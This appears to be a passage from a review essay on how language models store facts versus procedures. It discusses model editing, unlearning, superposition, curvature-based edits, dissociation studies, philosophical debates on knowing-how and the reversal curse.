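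These failures are good evidence that an edit changes much less in a model than learning a fact changes in a person, but they are weaker evidence about storage. We would expect one-way edits from a memory that looks up facts by subject, and MLP layers could store the reverse fact separately. The results on grammar are also compatible with MLP layers storing both facts and grammatical patterns. Those results are evidence against the claim that MLP layers do nothing but store facts, and they are a reason not to use this search to identify a store of facts.

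### Testing whether the old fact is still there

Hase and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer, but an edit that only hides the old fact can pass that test. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, looked for what remained of the old fact. They suspected that causal tracing and similar methods tend to pick out the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, because these components affect the output most directly. Editing them could leave the fact in the residual stream, where a different prompt might still retrieve it. Guo and colleagues therefore edited the MLP layers that look the fact up.

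They identified these layers in two ways. For facts about which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays, they trained linear classifiers to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. More varied facts have too many possible answers for such classifiers, so they used path patching to find the components that directly affect the answer's score, and then the MLP layers that most influence the score through those components.

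Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the chosen weights of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In one task, the models had to learn a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping other facts and their general language ability. For comparison, Guo and colleagues edited the same number of parameters in components chosen by tracing or at random. They also tried editing all the MLP layers and editing the whole model.

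After editing models' facts about which sports athletes play, researchers asked for the sports in multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the edits. They also retrained each edited model on the true answers to half of the changed facts and tested it on the other half, because relearning some of the old facts may bring back the rest if the edit only blocked access to them. Finally, they used classifiers to check whether the old sport was still readable in intermediate layers.

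Edits to the lookup layers were more robust than the others. The old answers were harder to retrieve with multiple-choice questions and came back more slowly or not at all after retraining, and the intermediate layers reflected the new answer more closely. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes did worse. These edits had changed the extraction components more than the lookup layers, as Guo and colleagues had suspected. Editing the lookup layers also worked better than editing all the MLP layers or a random selection of them, so the advantage did not come simply from leaving attention unchanged.

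This answers part of the criticism well. Hase and colleagues showed that a researcher can change an answer by editing many places, but an edit seems to remove the old fact in fewer places. The evidence from classifiers is partly circular for the athletes, because Guo and colleagues had also used classifiers to choose the layers, but the multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this problem. The results support the view that MLP layers store facts about named subjects. They do not show which weights within those layers store any one fact, because the edits could change entire matrices.

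Facts can also survive training meant to delete them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the information rather than remove it. A model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that its weights no longer contain the fact.

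### Superposition and the choice of unit

ROME and the method from Guo and colleagues both edit an MLP layer or a matrix within it. Dai and colleagues instead chose single neurons. This would locate a fact much more precisely, but superposition may make neurons the wrong unit.

Suppose that two neurons in a gated layer, where activations can be negative, represent three features with these patterns of activation:

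A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can detect A by taking the dot product of the current pattern with A and turning negative results into zero. The result is 1 when only A is present and zero when only B or only C is. B and C can be detected the same way, so two neurons can represent three features as long as the features seldom occur together. Setting the first neuron to zero erases A, but it also lowers the signals for B and C from 1 to about 0.75. A researcher who tested only A would call the first neuron the neuron for A and miss that it also helps represent B and C.

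Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such neurons as widespread in language models and as a fundamental difficulty in explaining what a neuron does. This was the usual view until several studies challenged it in late 2026.

### The dispute over neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, helped produce some of that evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which both have. He proposes that neurons usually acquire new meanings by branching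 out from old ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one thing. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but according to the blog thezvi, that figure is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent.

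Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the attempt to explain how models look up athletes' sports, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also objected that it defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. This worry matters more for locating facts than his other objections do, because a neuron with one obvious function may also contribute a little to many facts, and a fact may depend on many such small contributions.

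In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues supported the essay with more systematic experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is one of the researchers, so the study is not independent. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass increased the loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also found that most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the others. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

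The ablation shows that a few strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions at any one time. It does not show that 92 per cent of the neurons are dispensable, because a neuron that is weak in one text may be strong in another. It also does not show that each fact depends on only a few neurons. A small average increase in loss could hide serious damage to the model's recall of rare facts, which ordinary text seldom requires.

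Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined factual recall more directly. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, and tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

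Researchers found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. This suggests that recall can have interpretable parts even when no single neuron stores the answer. Nanda and colleagues had been more pessimistic about finding such parts after studying how models recall facts about athletes.

A neuron with a clear meaning may still not be where a fact is stored, as one of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 makes "John" a more likely output for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. If the model relies on this neuron, removing it could damage both answers. But the neuron's output vector contains only "John", so the links to the program and the Gospel must come from whatever activates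 it. A researcher who tested only the Gospel question might wrongly conclude that the neuron stores who wrote the book.

For most facts, the best candidate for a location is therefore a set of neurons and their connections, and the sets for different facts may overlap. Arora and colleagues' circuits suggest that such sets can be small enough to study. Whatever the unit, a sound claim that certain weights store a fact would have to show that:

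1. A simple classifier can read the answer from their output much better than from their input, since otherwise they may only be passing it on.
2. After researchers change the weights, the old answer no longer appears in other question formats or intermediate layers, and does not return when the model relearns similar facts.
3. A change of the same size to other weights does not work equally well.
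4. The change leaves other facts, grammar and unrelated procedures intact.
5. The conclusion still holds when researchers disable possible backups along with the weights.

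## Whether facts and procedures can be damaged separately

If facts and procedures can each be damaged without damaging the other (a double dissociation), they depend on at least partly different weights, whichever modules those weights are in. Neuropsychologists looked for double dissociations in human memory long before anyone looked for them in language models.

### Patients who learned without remembering

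The review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes a 1980 experiment in which Neal Cohen and Larry Squire taught people with amnesia to read words in mirror writing. Eight patients and six controls read aloud from cards that each showed three reversed nouns. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking, three had amnesia after electroconvulsive therapy, and one had brain damage. They practised on three consecutive days and were tested again 13 weeks later. Half of the cards were shown repeatedly, and the rest were always new.

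The patients became faster at reading new words, although they tended to forget that they had practised. Both groups improved more on repeated words than on new ones, but the controls gained more from the repetition. The patients had therefore learned a skill they could apply to new words, but their memory for particular words was poor. Cohen and Squire called this a dissociation of knowing how and knowing that.

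The experiment shows only that recall can be impaired without skill learning, not the reverse, so learning to read mirror writing might just demand less of memory than recalling a training session. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* describes research that found short-term and long-term memory each impaired without the other. Amnesic patients had poor long-term memory but normal short-term memory. Some patients with damage to the left hemisphere could hold only about two digits in mind but had no apparent difficulty storing new information for the long term, so the results can't be explained by one ability being more fragile than the other.

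It is also unclear exactly which ability amnesia spares. The amnesic patient HM improved over three days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering the earlier sessions. But *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that his performance did depend on knowing facts, because the experimenters gave him spoken instructions at every session and he used them. A researcher can likewise give a language model a fact in the prompt. Comparing its answers with and without the supplied fact helps to distinguish losing the fact from losing the ability to use it.

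### Directions that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for parts of a model that are necessary for memorised text but not for reasoning. They chose directions in the space of a weight matrix, which are patterns of changes to many weights at once, rather than layers or neurons.

They ranked the directions by curvature, which measures how sensitive the model's loss is to a change. If a direction has curvature h, moving the trained weights a small distance δ along it raises the loss by about:

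½ · h · δ²

Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a slight change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large amount of text, which reverses the pattern. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 passages all use one direction, with a curvature of 1 for each passage. Another direction matters to only one passage, where its curvature is 100. The average curvature is then 1 for the shared direction and 0.1 for the other. The second direction looks ten times flatter even though it is vital to one passage, and removing it would barely affect the average loss.

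Computing the curvature exactly is impractical. A matrix of 1,000 by 4,000 has 4 million weights, and a full description of its curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, or 16 trillion in all. Merullo and colleagues used an existing approximation called K-FAC:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

F is the Fisher information matrix, used here in place of the curvature. A is the average of a·aᵀ, where a is the weight matrix's input vector. G is the average of g·gᵀ, where g measures how a small change in each of the matrix's outputs would change the loss. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. In the example, G and A together have only 17 million entries.

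The eigenvectors of A, written vⱼ, are patterns that occur in the inputs, and each has an eigenvalue μⱼ that is larger if the pattern is common and strong. The eigenvectors of G, written uᵢ, are patterns in the output, with eigenvalues λᵢ that are larger if the loss is sensitive to them. The weight matrix W is a sum of components that each link one input pattern to one output pattern:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

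curvature of component (i, j) = λᵢ · μⱼ

The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. Keeping 60 per cent of the curvature can mean removing most of a matrix's components. For example, if the eigenvalues are 5 and 1 for G and 4 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1. The largest alone makes up more than 60 per cent of the total of 30, so the edit removes the other three.

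Merullo and colleagues estimated G and A from about 20 million tokens and applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They changed only the two matrices that hold the neurons' input vectors in MLP layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60 per cent of the curvature.

### What the edit damaged

To measure memorisation, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the model's training data. Given 64 tokens of each passage, the model could produce the next 48 exactly. They chose the settings of the edit using only half of the passages, then tested it on the other half and on 512 historical quotations.

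| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept | Example, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4 → 81.2% |
| Questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0 → 72.0% |
| Facts with no source | 74–86% | TriviaQA alone: 78.0 → 64.8% |
| Maths that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5 → 44.7% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Historical quotations: 99.9 → 16.1% |

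The two TriviaQA results are the most useful for separating facts from procedures. The edited model's score fell by 13.2 percentage points when it had to recall the answers, but by only 4 when the prompt included a relevant page. The model could evidently still understand the questions and find answers in a text, so most of the loss was in recall from the weights.

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, and ordered them by how often their subjects and answers appear together in training text. Accuracy on the most common relations changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78 per cent of its original value. One would expect this if the edit removes directions that few inputs use. The order is approximate because it came from an earlier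 model with different training data.

Some tests of knowledge show little or no loss after the edit. On OpenBookQA, which asks elementary science questions, the model scored 80.4 per cent before the edit and 80.0 per cent after it, without the relevant fact in the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, its score in history fell only from 34.7 to 33.1 per cent, and its score in psychology rose slightly. Both tests list the possible answers, so a model may only need to recognise the right one, and many of the facts they cover are probably common. The edit seems to impair recall of specific, less common answers more than knowledge in general.

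The edited model made arithmetic errors even when the rest of its solution was intact. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same solution as the original and correctly worked out 80 and 160, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its accuracy on computer science questions stayed at about 26 per cent. In another set of tests, its score for counting objects in a list fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent, so the damage extends beyond written sums.

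The model could still reason logically after the edit, but there is little evidence that it got better at it. The improvement on Boolean expressions amounts to 12 questions out of 250. In an example Merullo and colleagues give, the edited model answers correctly and the original does not, but both wrongly treat "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model gets the right answer because it then combines this result with "False" using "and", where the original used "or".

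The edit also harmed the model in general, raising its perplexity on other text from 19.04 to 22.84. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a higher value means worse predictions. A general decline may first affect tasks that need one exact answer, and reciting 48 tokens in a row without an error is the strictest task in the table.

A test on image classifiers avoids some of these complications, because the researchers decided in advance what the model had to memorise. They gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels, which no rule could predict. A similar edit cut the share of these images that the model gave their random labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and the edited model gave 66.5 per cent of them their true labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The flat directions therefore held arbitrary associations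 that interfered with a general ability. But an image classifier has no attention heads that retrieve facts about named subjects, so the result is better evidence for the method than for any account of how language models recall facts.

### Where the line falls

The results do not fit well with the view that MLP layers store facts while attention carries out procedures. Merullo and colleagues changed only MLP matrices, yet arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. Both depended on the same part of those matrices, and removing that part left logic largely intact. The useful distinction is therefore within the MLP layers, between directions used for much of the model's text and directions used for little of it.

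That line doesn't separate facts from procedures. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, survived about as well as logical reasoning, while arithmetic, which is a procedure, fared worse than facts. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with components that each help with only some sums, as the heuristics account of arithmetic suggests. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and add that a precise and sophisticated mechanism could also depend on flat directions if few inputs need it.

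In the experiments, a task's use of the flat directions helped to predict the damage. In the edited layers, memorised passages activated these directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions did, and simple arithmetic also activated them more than ordinary text did. The pattern of losses is therefore less likely to be an accident. This result doesn't show that the directions left in place carry out logical reasoning, because the model might do that in attention or in the 29 unedited MLP layers.

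The experiment shows that an edit can damage facts while largely sparing logic, but it doesn't show the reverse. Merullo and colleagues don't report testing the opposite edit, which would remove the directions with the highest curvature. The results would also be hard to interpret, because those directions matter for most text and removing them would probably damage facts, grammar and logic together.

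A comparison in the same study comes closer to a double dissociation. BalancedSubnet is an existing method that switches off individual MLP weights to make a model forget chosen passages. Merullo and colleagues applied it to the same model and adjusted it to do similar general damage, with a perplexity of 23.59.

| Accuracy | Original | Flat directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
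| TriviaQA, no source | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Judging whether arguments are valid | 54.0% | 52.0% | 45.2% |
| Choosing the natural order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| Sorting words | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0.4% |

Removing flat directions did more harm to facts and arithmetic, while BalancedSubnet did more harm to judging arguments, ordering adjectives and sorting words. A perplexity of about 23 therefore cannot by itself explain the losses on facts. But the table is poor evidence that BalancedSubnet destroys procedures, because some of its low scores may come from the repetitive nonsense it makes the model produce after memorised text and sometimes after ordinary text.

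Switching off the Engram table likewise impaired factual recall much more than reading comprehension, but again there was no matching experiment that tried to impair comprehension more than recall. Dong and colleagues found effects in both directions, but they trained separate networks for each task rather than one model that could do both.

### Disabling recall and reasoning in one model

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report damaging recall and reasoning separately in one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared the model's activity on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions to find the layers, heads and neurons that responded differently to the two. They then disabled the components that responded more to one kind of question and measured both recall and reasoning.

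| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those that favoured recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those that favoured reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| A random set of the same size | −2% | −2% |

A double dissociation requires this pattern, but the experiment is too small to provide strong evidence of one. With 30 questions of each kind, one question equals 3.3 percentage points, so the two large effects amount to only four or five questions each.

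The questions don't separate recall from reasoning cleanly either. A typical recall question asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The model could answer that from memory. Other reasoning questions are puzzles in which the model has to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. It can hardly have memorised the answers, but the puzzles also differ from a short question about a capital in length, vocabulary and form. Some of the components that favoured reasoning may therefore only process unfamiliar words.

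The reported locations are also inconsistent. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers support recall and deeper ones support reasoning. But in their list of layers with a stable preference, layers 1, 2 and 18 favour reasoning, and the 15 that favour recall include layers 17, 19 and 25. The abstract also extends the finding to Llama 3 and Mistral models, although the method section describes experiments only on Qwen and the conclusion leaves the other two model families for later work.

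### A single direction for recall and reasoning

Another proposal is that the division lies in the residual stream instead of the weights. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Hong and colleagues report that activations for prompts that need reasoning and prompts that need memory lie at different ends of one direction. If the model uses this direction to switch between the two, researchers should be able to impair either ability by shifting the activations along it.

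Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether such a direction stays the same when a model receives more training. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, and the prompts were 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. At each layer, the direction was the difference between two averages:

d = (average vector for mathematics) − (average vector for facts)

At the best layer, a prompt's position along d was enough to identify its type with 99.75 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions of the stream did no better.

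Nabi then compared the model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The direction that best separated the two groups of prompts had moved. Its cosine similarity with the original direction averaged only 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees, and was lowest in the middle layers, at 0.17. A direction fitted to the new version still identified the type of prompt with 99.5 per cent accuracy, so the information was still there.

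A low similarity doesn't prove that the old direction had stopped working. Even within the original model, two fitting methods produced directions with a similarity of only about 0.73 in one middle layer, although both separated the prompts almost perfectly. Many directions can distinguish two groups that differ as much as these do.

The more serious problem is that the direction may reflect the topic of the prompt rather than whether the model is about to recall or to reason. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, and a simple classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained was 96 per cent accurate. Nabi acknowledges this, and ran no experiments that changed the activations. The study is a good reason not to treat a direction from one version of a model as a fixed location, but it provides no evidence about whether damage along that direction would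 impair one ability and spare the other.

### Neurons shared by families of tasks

The most thorough evidence of selective damage comes from a study of 46 tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, grouped the tasks into four families that, in people, depend on different brain networks:

- Language has 8 tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject.
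- Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, covering arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning has 9 tasks, on properties such as buoyancy and stability.
- Social reasoning has 9 tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after winning a competition.

Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues gave every MLP neuron a score:

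score = (z_original − z_alternative) · ∂L/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation on each problem, and L is the difference between the scores of the two answers. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the problems and the answer is sensitive to that difference. The formula estimates the results of activation patching without requiring a separate run for every neuron.

In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same family and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different families. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely reproduced the four families.

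They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative problem, and measured the effect on the other tasks.

| Family of the task whose neurons they changed | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that family | Loss of accuracy on other families |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
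| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The damage is selective in both directions, so differences in fragility can't explain it. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average value gave similar results. The neurons of the different families were also in the same middle and late layers, so removing whole layers could not have revealed this division.

Tasks in one family share vocabulary as well as a type of reasoning, and the shared vocabulary could produce some of the overlap. Han and colleagues found that overlap still carried information about a task's family after they accounted for how similar the prompts were. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of physical and social words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain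 the whole pattern, though GPT-2 is an imperfect comparison because it is so much weaker than the other models.

Earlier results were less consistent. *The LLM Language Network* (2024) found units whose removal severely impaired language tasks, while removing random units did not. But using the same method, it found similar networks for reasoning and social abilities in only some models. Han and colleagues chose neurons differently and used larger models, and either difference could explain their more consistent result.

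None of the 46 tasks directly tests factual recall. The study therefore shows that researchers can damage one kind of procedure without much harm to others, but not that they can damage procedures without harming facts. The physical tasks come closest to testing this, because a model needs some knowledge of materials to say that a calm lake reflects sunlight and ploughed earth absorbs it. Damaging the neurons for formal reasoning had little effect on these tasks, but this knowledge is much more general than a specific fact such as the name of a company's chief executive.

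The grouping of arithmetic with logic also seems to conflict with the curvature experiment, where performance fell sharply on arithmetic but not on logic. Both results can be right if the two tasks share some of their most important neurons but arithmetic also relies on narrow directions within the matrices that feed those neurons. Han and colleagues changed whole neurons, which would disrupt both tasks, while Merullo and colleagues left the neurons in place and removed some of the patterns they respond to.

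A more direct test would add a family of recall tasks to this design. Researchers could pair prompts such as "The Space Needle is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then check whether the neurons for such facts matter to arithmetic and whether the neurons for arithmetic matter to facts. But facts might not form a single family. In BERT, the neurons that Dai and colleagues found for facts with different relations hardly overlapped, so removing those for capital cities might leave a model's knowledge of athletes intact. Recall of capitals would then be as separate from recall of athletes as it is from addition, and researchers could not remove facts as a class by removing a small set of neurons.

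## Whether knowing-that and knowing-how fit a network's weights

Researchers who try to locate or damage facts and procedures separately assume that a network's weights contain two kinds of thing. Some people doubt this. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing-that and knowing-how are different even in people, and their arguments help clarify what would count as a stored fact in a network.

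### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle opposed the idea that acting intelligently means first thinking of some truth and then applying it. In a lecture in 1945 and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he objected that this idea leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version of the argument from three assumptions:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to do it.
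2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, one must first contemplate it.

Contemplating a proposition is an action, so it also requires knowing-how. By the second assumption, this knowing-how consists in knowing another proposition, which one must also contemplate first, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act. Ryle blamed the second assumption for this regress.

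Gilbert Ryle argued that if knowing how were a kind of knowing that, every action would require an endless series of earlier acts of contemplation. His critics reject other assumptions in the argument. Someone leaving a room usually turns the doorknob without contemplating the proposition that this opens the door, so people can use knowledge of a fact without contemplating it. It is also doubtful that people use know-how in things they do unintentionally, since a clumsy person who trips isn't using a skill, unlike a clown who tumbles on purpose. If people can contemplate a proposition without intending to, that contemplation need not use know-how, and the regress stops.

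Ryle also borrowed an argument from Lewis Carroll that is harder to dismiss. A student accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion, and adding more such truths does not help. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how". Likewise, if a transformer stored the rule for choosing between "Mary" and "John" as a statement, it would still need some mechanism to apply it. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, the attention heads carry out the rule without needing a stored statement of it.

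### The answer that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that

Most philosophers sided with Ryle for decades. In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued against him that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that, partly on grammatical grounds. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if she knows a proposition that answers the question of where she could find one. "Mary knows how to swim" has a similar form, so it should be true if there is a way of swimming that she knows is a way she could swim.

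The obvious objection is that someone can know this and still be unable to swim. A beginner could learn it from an instructor who points at a swimmer and says, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too." Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view reply that knowing how to swim requires knowing the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", which differs from knowing it by watching. Critics find this notion obscure and suspect that it reintroduces knowing-how under another name.

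The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea of a practical mode of presentation by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already perform, so a machine that represents a task this way can also do it. If a practical mode of presentation requires nothing more, a circuit that adds numbers might qualify, and the two sides would disagree more about what to call the circuit than about how it works.

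The grammatical evidence is also disputed. Russian has a verb for knowing how to do something, and this verb never introduces a question, so the parallel with "knows where" does not hold in Russian. *Against intellectualism* (Noë, 2005) argues that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

### What either theory predicts about mechanism

Neither Ryle's theory nor Stanley and Williamson's predicts where a network would keep its facts and procedures. Ryle treats knowing how to add as an ability, and two abilities can depend on the same parts, as typing and playing the piano both depend on the fingers. The finding that MLP layers contribute to both recall and arithmetic is therefore not evidence against Ryle. Nor does it support Stanley and Williamson, since two kinds of knowledge can share components without one being a form of the other.

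Finding separate components for facts and procedures wouldn't settle the dispute any better. Even if knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that, a brain or a network could keep it separate from other knowledge of facts. Stanley and Williamson could accept that amnesic patients learn to read mirror writing while forgetting the lessons, and say that amnesia spares knowledge in its practical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* goes further and argues that any appeal to mental representations in this dispute begs the question against Ryle.

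Both theories are also about what a knower can do or grasp, and ability alone is not enough for knowing-how. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. The smoke doesn't bother him, but he hates how she unconsciously taps on the cigarette packet. Susie can reliably annoy Joe, yet she does not know how to, probably because she cannot do it intentionally by this method. GPT-J usually adds two-digit numbers correctly, but patching its activations cannot show whether it does so intentionally. Experiments on mechanisms can at most show whether a network has two kinds of organisation that correspond to the two kinds of knowledge.

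### Recall as a disposition

The strongest reason to doubt that the distinction fits a network's weights is that a "stored fact" is itself a disposition to produce an output. In the two-neuron memory described earlier, the fact that Paris is the capital of France amounted to raising the score of "Paris" when the input was mainly about France. An adding circuit is likewise disposed to output the sum of the numbers it receives. Recall in a large model also takes several steps, as a procedure does. On this view, everything in the weights is a procedure, and "fact" is a name for procedures that apply to very few inputs.

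This view would help explain why removing flat directions from MLP matrices harmed arithmetic and rare facts but largely spared common facts and logic. The edit separated directions by how widely the model uses them, and on this view facts and procedures differ only in that respect.

But if the argument relies only on the absence of statements in the weights, it would also imply that people don't know facts, since nobody has found sentences written in human synapses either. People clearly do know facts. If the distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how applies to people, it must depend on how their dispositions are organised, and the same could be true of a network.

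### One belief, many uses

One answer is that knowing a fact means being able to use it flexibly. The British philosopher Gareth Evans compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food, while the person can also use the belief to warn a friend, serve the food to an enemy or throw it away, depending on what else they believe and want.

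Stephen Stich made a related distinction in a 1978 paper. Beliefs are inferentially integrated, meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to produce new ones. The information a person's language system uses to process grammar is not integrated this way. Suppose someone believes that if a certain grammatical rule holds, a famous linguist is wrong. Even if their language system contains the rule, they will not conclude from it that the linguist is wrong.

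Evans also proposed a generality constraint on thought. Someone who can think that France is large and that Japan is an island should also be able to think that Japan is large and that France is an island, even if they don't believe it. This constraint is about whether a concept can be used in many thoughts, whereas Stich's test is about whether a belief can be used in many inferences, so a system could pass one and do poorly on the other.

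People don't pass these tests perfectly either. Most know the alphabet but struggle to recite it backwards. Someone who thinks of stored facts as dispositions could accept both tests and say that a belief is just a disposition that shows up in many kinds of behavior. That view is reasonable, but someone who holds it still accepts a real difference between a network that can only complete a familiar sentence and one that can use the same information to answer questions, make comparisons and draw inferences. Researchers have measured this difference in several ways.

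### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often fail to make a very simple inference: if Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington.

Researchers trained models on invented celebrities, pairing names and descriptions at random so that the pairs could not have appeared in earlier training data. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) summarises the result, a model trained on "A is B" was no more likely to produce "A" after "B is" than any random name or phrase. The failure also occurred with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother 79 per cent of the time, but given the mother's name, it could name the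 celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

The same models could usually reverse a statement in the prompt, so they had the procedure for reversing statements but could not apply it to a fact in their weights. On Stich's test, the stored fact looks more like the rat's aversion than like a belief, at least for this inference. This failure also suggests that a model that can state a famous fact in both directions may have learned two separate associations.

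Later studies have found exceptions to the reversal curse and reduced it, but have not eliminated it. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports that models can go from description to name in multiple-choice questions, where both are in the prompt, but only if the training sentences put the name first. A fact learned in one direction can thus be used in more than one way. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts appear rarely. They trained models on each text in both directions, keeping the words within names in their normal order, and greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

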